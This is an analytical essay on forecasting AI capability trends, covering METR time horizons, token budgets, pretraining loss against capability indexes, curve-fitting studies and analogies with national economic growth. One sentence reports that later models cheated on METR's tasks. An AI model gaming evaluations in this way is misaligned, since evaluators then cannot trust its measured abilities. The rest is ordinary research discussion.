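On one set of cybersecurity tasks, the best models had an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours. About 8% of the tasks needed at least 10 million tokens before any model solved them, so they would have looked impossible under the smaller limit.

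The token limit distorts the measured trend as well as the level. Across 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, the number of tokens an agent needed rose roughly in line with the time a person needed. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks distinguish new models from old ones. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that rate, a time horizon that seemed to double every 4.7 months would double about every 3 months. Extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. The institute found no such benefit on HealthBench, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

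Twenty times the tokens made the horizon seven times as long, so in growth accounting terms, part of the increase comes from extra input. Testing a model with more tokens gives a better idea of what it can do at its best, which matters for judging danger. Comparisons of models as workers make more sense when they hold cost constant or set it against what a person would charge for the same task.

### GPT-4o and o3

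The measures differ most on two OpenAI models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used to argue against relying on loss alone. The scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

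GPT-4o and o3 have nearly identical losses, but o3 scores 22 points higher, which at 5 points per doubling would make its time horizon about 20 times as long. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored well below o3. Epoch AI publishes similar scores, 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3, so the pattern is not specific to Anthropic's index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, with scores of 130, 133 and 140.

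Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't capture gains from that training or from letting a model reason for longer. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates the least a model can do but not the most. Capability scores can also mislead, because a one-time change in training can make them jump while the underlying model stays the same.

### How much could be an artefact

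Each of these measures has serious faults, but they broadly agree. Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion from capability to time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. Epoch AI also found that progress on both measures sped up in 2024. An error specific to one set of tests would be unlikely to appear in the other.

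The two indexes are less independent than they look, because both lean towards programming and problems with checkable answers, which developers have trained their models to solve. In 2024 researchers also released many harder reasoning tests, just as reasoning models arrived. If those tests separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, the change in tests could make both indexes rise faster at the same time. WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on.

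Better evidence comes from results that don't depend on a scale. By late 2026 AI systems had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Some of their proofs were in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a proof that merely looks right fails. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that is much easier than judging a long proof. Measurement error cannot explain these results. However, they don't give a growth rate, and they come from a field where models can be trained against an automatic checker.

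Some Soviet achievements were equally hard to dispute. The Soviet Union put the satellite Sputnik into orbit in 1957 and began to make more steel than the United States in the early 1970s. Both achievements showed what the state could do in fields it had chosen to favour. People who took them as signs of the whole economy's strength were wrong to generalise from them.

Other physical indicators helped expose errors in the official account. Khanin checked growth reported in roubles against quantities such as how much electricity and material industry used. The Soviet Union claimed steady progress in farming but became a large importer of grain in the 1970s. Reported infant deaths rose from 22.9 per thousand births in 1971 to 27.9 in 1974, after which the government stopped publishing the figure. Later researchers thought part of the rise came from better recording of deaths in Central Asia.

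## How well extrapolating AI trends has worked

Some forecasts based on AI trends are now old enough to check. In 2025 METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and predicted that AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years. By 2026 METR's chart showed a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes. The table extends both rates from that model and compares the projections with METR's later estimates, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

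| Model | Released | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.0 hours | 3.9 hours | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 2.1 hours | 4.3 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.6 hours | 6.0 hours | 12.0 hours |

Within a year, the best model's time horizon was more than four times as long as the original seven-month doubling trend implied, and longer than even the four-month trend implied. The comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks in early 2026, and few of its tasks were long enough to test Opus 4.6 properly. Metavert adds that later models either exceeded the range of the tasks or cheated on them, which made comparisons harder.

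The growth rate of time horizons doesn't seem to depend much on how METR times people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that some tasks have no reliable human times, so METR uses experts' estimates for them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the calculation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The analysis could not test whether METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could bias the results.

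METR's November 2026 update found that the exponential trend was continuing on tasks with checkable answers. There is much less evidence about other work. Newsroom America reports that on designing AI evaluations, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two grades show progress, but they aren't enough to estimate a growth rate. OpenAI also reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

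### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

When a curve steepens, the rate of progress may have changed, or a few good models may have come out close together. To distinguish between these, Epoch AI's April 2026 study, which attributed a recent acceleration to reasoning models, compared how well different curves predicted data they had not been fitted to.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves of score against time to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another index built from WeirdML.

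| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | Steady progress |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and rate |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet | The rate may change once |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c × ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The rate rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by p |
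| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | The rate rises in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite progress at a finite date |

The time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means a constant doubling time, and the exponential curve means doubling times that keep getting shorter.

Epoch AI tested each curve by fitting it to only the early models in each series, usually four or five data points, and measuring its errors on later models. It then added one more data point and repeated the process. Before comparing the curves, it had chosen errors over the next six months as its main criterion. It also checked whether dropping a single model, or a block of dates, would change which curve performed best.

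The two separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the estimate of the new rate is imprecise. A single straight line fit the WeirdML results, but WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in rate would be hard to detect.

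This is good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast the change. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so a forecaster in June 2024 had no reasoning models to fit the second line to. Although each fit used only earlier data, the researchers knew about the change when they chose the curves. The study also provides little evidence about whether a slowdown is coming, because only the two curves made of separate lines could bend downwards.

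### A ceiling fitted too early

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a curve that does bend downwards. A sigmoid, or logistic curve, rises exponentially at first, then almost in a straight line, and finally levels off:

h = M / (1 + e^(−g × (t − u)))

Here h is the time horizon, M is its ceiling, g is the early growth rate, and u is the date of the inflection point, when growth in hours per month is fastest and h has reached half of M. METR had also tried a sigmoid and put the inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues used 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and put it at 6 June 2025, which was already in the past.

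The two results can differ so much because data from before the bend contain almost no information about the ceiling. When t is well before u, the formula is close to

h ≈ M × e^(−g × u) × e^(g × t)

Only the product M × e^(−g × u) affects the curve. Making the ceiling ten times as high and moving the inflection later by ln(10)/g gives nearly the same curve. With a seven-month doubling time, that delay is 23 months. The table shows three curves that are almost identical today, when the horizon is one hour.

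| Months from now | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 23 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| 47 | 100 | 91 | 50 |
| 70 | 1,000 | 500 | 91 |

After almost two years, the lowest curve is only 9% below the exponential one, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's horizon. The difference becomes obvious around the time the lowest curve reaches half its ceiling. Early data therefore can't show whether there is a ceiling, even if an exponential fits them well.

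Ge and colleagues got a definite date partly because of how they measured errors. They minimised squared errors in minutes, so missing GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds by any factor below a hundred would hardly affect the fit. The fit depended mainly on the newest models, whose horizons had risen roughly in a straight line for a year, as they would in the middle of a sigmoid. METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a twofold miss the same weight whether the horizon is short or long.

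By the first standard, the sigmoid was typically off by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair and that they judged every curve on the data they had used to fit it. They say they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

Even so, the simple sigmoid's prediction can be tested against later models. The best models around June 2025 had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so the fitted ceiling must be about three or four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had passed that ceiling before the paper came out. Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, was released on 5 February 2026, the date printed on the paper.

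The paper's second model is harder to test. It multiplies a sigmoid for base models, which have had only pretraining, by a reasoning term that follows another sigmoid. The estimated inflection points were November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026, so it was also far too low for Opus 4.6. It predicted a plateau soon after July, but METR's November update found none on checkable tasks.

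The argument for the second model is better than its dates. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several sigmoids, with inflection points spread over time, can grow roughly exponentially until the last one matures. Each sigmoid represents a method that levels off, and new methods keep the total rising. But in the version they analyse mathematically, the growth rate falls as each method matures. A fixed set of methods can therefore never produce acceleration, so the 2024 speed-up required a new one. The forecast depends on whether developers will keep finding methods as productive as reasoning, a question left open in the paper.

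### The stall of 2024

Sceptics took the late-2024 news about OpenAI's Orion model as a sign that pretraining had stalled. OpenAI's loss figures now show that the sceptics were partly right. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

GPT-4.5 was the main exception. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI staff as saying that each whole version number meant about 100 times more compute, so a half step means about 10 times more. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, 10 times more compute should cut the reducible loss by 11%. In OpenAI's figures, the total loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.88 for GPT-4.5. That cuts the reducible loss by 4% if the lowest possible loss is 0.2, or by 7% if it is 0.5. By this estimate, GPT-4.5 improved less than the scaling law predicts, but a change of tokenizer between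 the two models may hide part of the improvement. The same staff said the loss had kept falling predictably.

The sceptics' larger mistake was to treat pretraining as the whole of AI progress. While OpenAI's loss was nearly flat, reasoning models raised its capability scores faster than before. The sceptics also generalised from OpenAI alone. Anthropic's loss kept falling during those years, as METR noted after Kaplan published its loss curve in December 2026.

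Raschka (2026) argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining never stalled and only got less attention than reinforcement learning. That is a fair description of the field, but OpenAI's models made very little progress on pretraining loss for almost three years. A sceptic who predicted this would have been right about pretraining but wrong about what AI models could do. Krugman's comparison of the Asian economies with the Soviet Union had a similar weakness, because other sources of growth can take over when one runs out.

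### The break in OpenAI's loss

The same figures show pretraining improving much faster in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined lines to them and placed the break in February 2026. The second line is about seven times as steep as the first (0.156 a year compared with 0.022). Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio could be from four to ten, depending on how METR fits the trend.

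A standard scaling law would predict the opposite, because cutting the reducible loss by the same percentage every year makes each year's drop slightly smaller than the last. Something else must have changed, unless Ord is right that the break comes from how OpenAI measured the loss.

The dates fit gw's explanation that OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems and was releasing a two-year backlog of research and unused compute. GPT-6.2 Astra came about five or six months after the model OpenAI's president described, which dates from around March 2026. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, which leaves time for one or more quick increases in scale. gw calls the backlog the null hypothesis and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out of its analysis.

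By a rough calculation, a two-year backlog of progress could be big enough to account for the fall in OpenAI's loss from about 0.90 to 0.76, the figure for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Two years of normal progress, with efficiency growing sixfold and compute 4.5-fold a year, would multiply effective compute by about 730. With an exponent of 0.05, the fall takes about 90 times the effective compute if the lowest possible loss is 0.2. If the lowest possible loss is 0.5, it takes about 5,500 times, and the backlog would not be enough.

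One detail in Mowshowitz's account also supports the backlog explanation. GPT-5.5, released in 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in early 2025. Part of the steep fall therefore only brought OpenAI's main models back to a loss the company had already reached with a larger model.

Another possible cause of the 2026 break is that AI systems had started to speed up pretraining research. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Since that burst would come after the break, the break may have had more ordinary causes, though AI could have contributed to both.

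Anthropic is the closest thing to a control group, because it had no comparable stall. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because OpenAI's curve was so flat beforehand. The difference between the companies fits the backlog explanation, since a company that had kept up with its own research would have less to release. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain any acceleration at Anthropic. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

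However, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026. In a note of 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length. Improving that ability can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss, and OpenAI's models have varied in how much they improved in this ability relative to loss. The explanation fits GPT-4o and o3, whose scores differed greatly at nearly the same loss. It would also mean that the rapid rise in OpenAI's scores in 2024 and 2025 had a different cause from their continued rise in 2026. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

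If they are right, a forecaster using the ECI in 2026 would have done well without knowing that the main cause of its growth had changed. A forecaster using the loss curve would have wrongly inferred slow progress before 2026 and a sevenfold acceleration afterward.

### Rebounds in national economies

Countries recovering from a war or a political disaster often grow very fast for a while. Their workers already know how to run the damaged factories and railways, so repairing these raises output a lot for little investment. West Germany's economy grew about 8% a year in the 1950s and between 4% and 5% in the 1960s, so a forecast that extended the 1950s rate would have been much too high.

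In the 1960s the Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy argued that the recovery from a war lasts longer than people expect. He reasoned that workers' skills keep improving in the meantime, so fast growth continues past the prewar level of output, until the economy reaches the level it would have had without the war.

OpenAI's position in gw's account is similar, since its research continued while its pretraining was stuck. The fitted lines imply that the loss fell about 0.19 between late 2022 and November 2026, or slightly less than 0.05 a year. If the company had only been catching up with a steady trend, its loss should fall at roughly that rate once the backlog is gone, which would be twice the old rate but a third of the recent one.

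In both Japan and China, a forecaster who identified an economic rebound and predicted a slowdown at its end would have been wrong for more than a decade. In 1956 the Japanese government declared in its economic white paper that growth through recovery was over and that further growth would have to come from modernisation. The diagnosis was sensible, but the economy grew by an average of nearly 10% a year until 1970, as firms adopted foreign methods. Krugman attributed part of China's improvement after 1978 to a one-time recovery from Mao's later years, and growth there stayed near 10% until about 2010.

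### National growth as a reference class

Pritchett and Summers found that only about 0.3 of a country's lead over average growth lasts into the next decade. An AI time horizon that doubles every seven months doubles 1.7 times a year, while the tenfold yearly growth that Metavert gives for the period since 2024 is 3.3 doublings a year. If 0.3 of that difference lasted, as with countries, the horizon would double 2.2 times a year, or about every five and a half months.

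The calculation is only an analogy, because AI forecasters have one frontier, a few leading companies that copy one another, and less than eight years of time-horizon data, rather than a sample of a hundred countries. They also don't know the average rate that AI progress should return to. The seven-month rate is just the average over an early part of the same series.

Countries also differ from AI developers in ways that could make AI growth either more or less persistent. A developer can raise its capital several-fold in a year, which no country can do, but it can also lose its funding much faster than a country can lose its savings. Chip density may be a better comparison, because it is a technical measure that doubled about every two years for decades while research effort grew. But chips are famous partly because their trend lasted, so a fair sample would also include technologies whose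 early exponential growth soon ended. National growth rates show how often fast growth ends, but they are not a reliable guide to when AI growth might slow or by how much.

### Telling a rebound from a lasting change

A one-time gain and a faster rate of progress can look alike for a year or two. dprkay (2026) shows this in *dprkay's Shortform* by redrawing METR's chart of Anthropic's capability scores. METR had found the scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When dprkay allowed for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, a larger model than the company's Opus series, the later slope was only 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 when dprkay assumed that the model's effect on research took ten weeks to appear. METR's evidence counts against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a faster rate fits quite well.

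The difference matters more in longer forecasts. If scores had been rising 15 points a year, a slope 1.9 times as steep would add about 27 points to the old trend over two years. A slope 1.63 times as steep would add about 19, and the jump would not be repeated.

For OpenAI, the clearest evidence would be the loss and training compute of its next few base models. Raschka asks for a plot of loss against compute. If the newest models lie on the same curve as the older ones, OpenAI caught up on scale. If their loss is much lower than that curve would give, its methods improved. A backlog of methods would produce one large improvement followed by smaller ones, while a lasting change would keep producing large improvements from model to model.

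The published series starts with GPT-3.5, so it covers almost none of the pre-stall trend that Jánossy's test relies on. It also can't be compared with Anthropic's. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared set of text for testing every leading developer's models. If Anthropic's loss on that text also kept falling several times faster than before 2026, a backlog at OpenAI would explain very little of the acceleration.

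Deliberate slowdowns would make the evidence harder to interpret. Larsen and colleagues warn that if developers agree to limit pretraining but keep improving their methods, the unused improvements will accumulate, and a company that later drops the limit could quickly return to near its original trend. The chart would then show another sudden acceleration, which forecasters could recognize as a rebound only if they knew which improvements the company had left unused.
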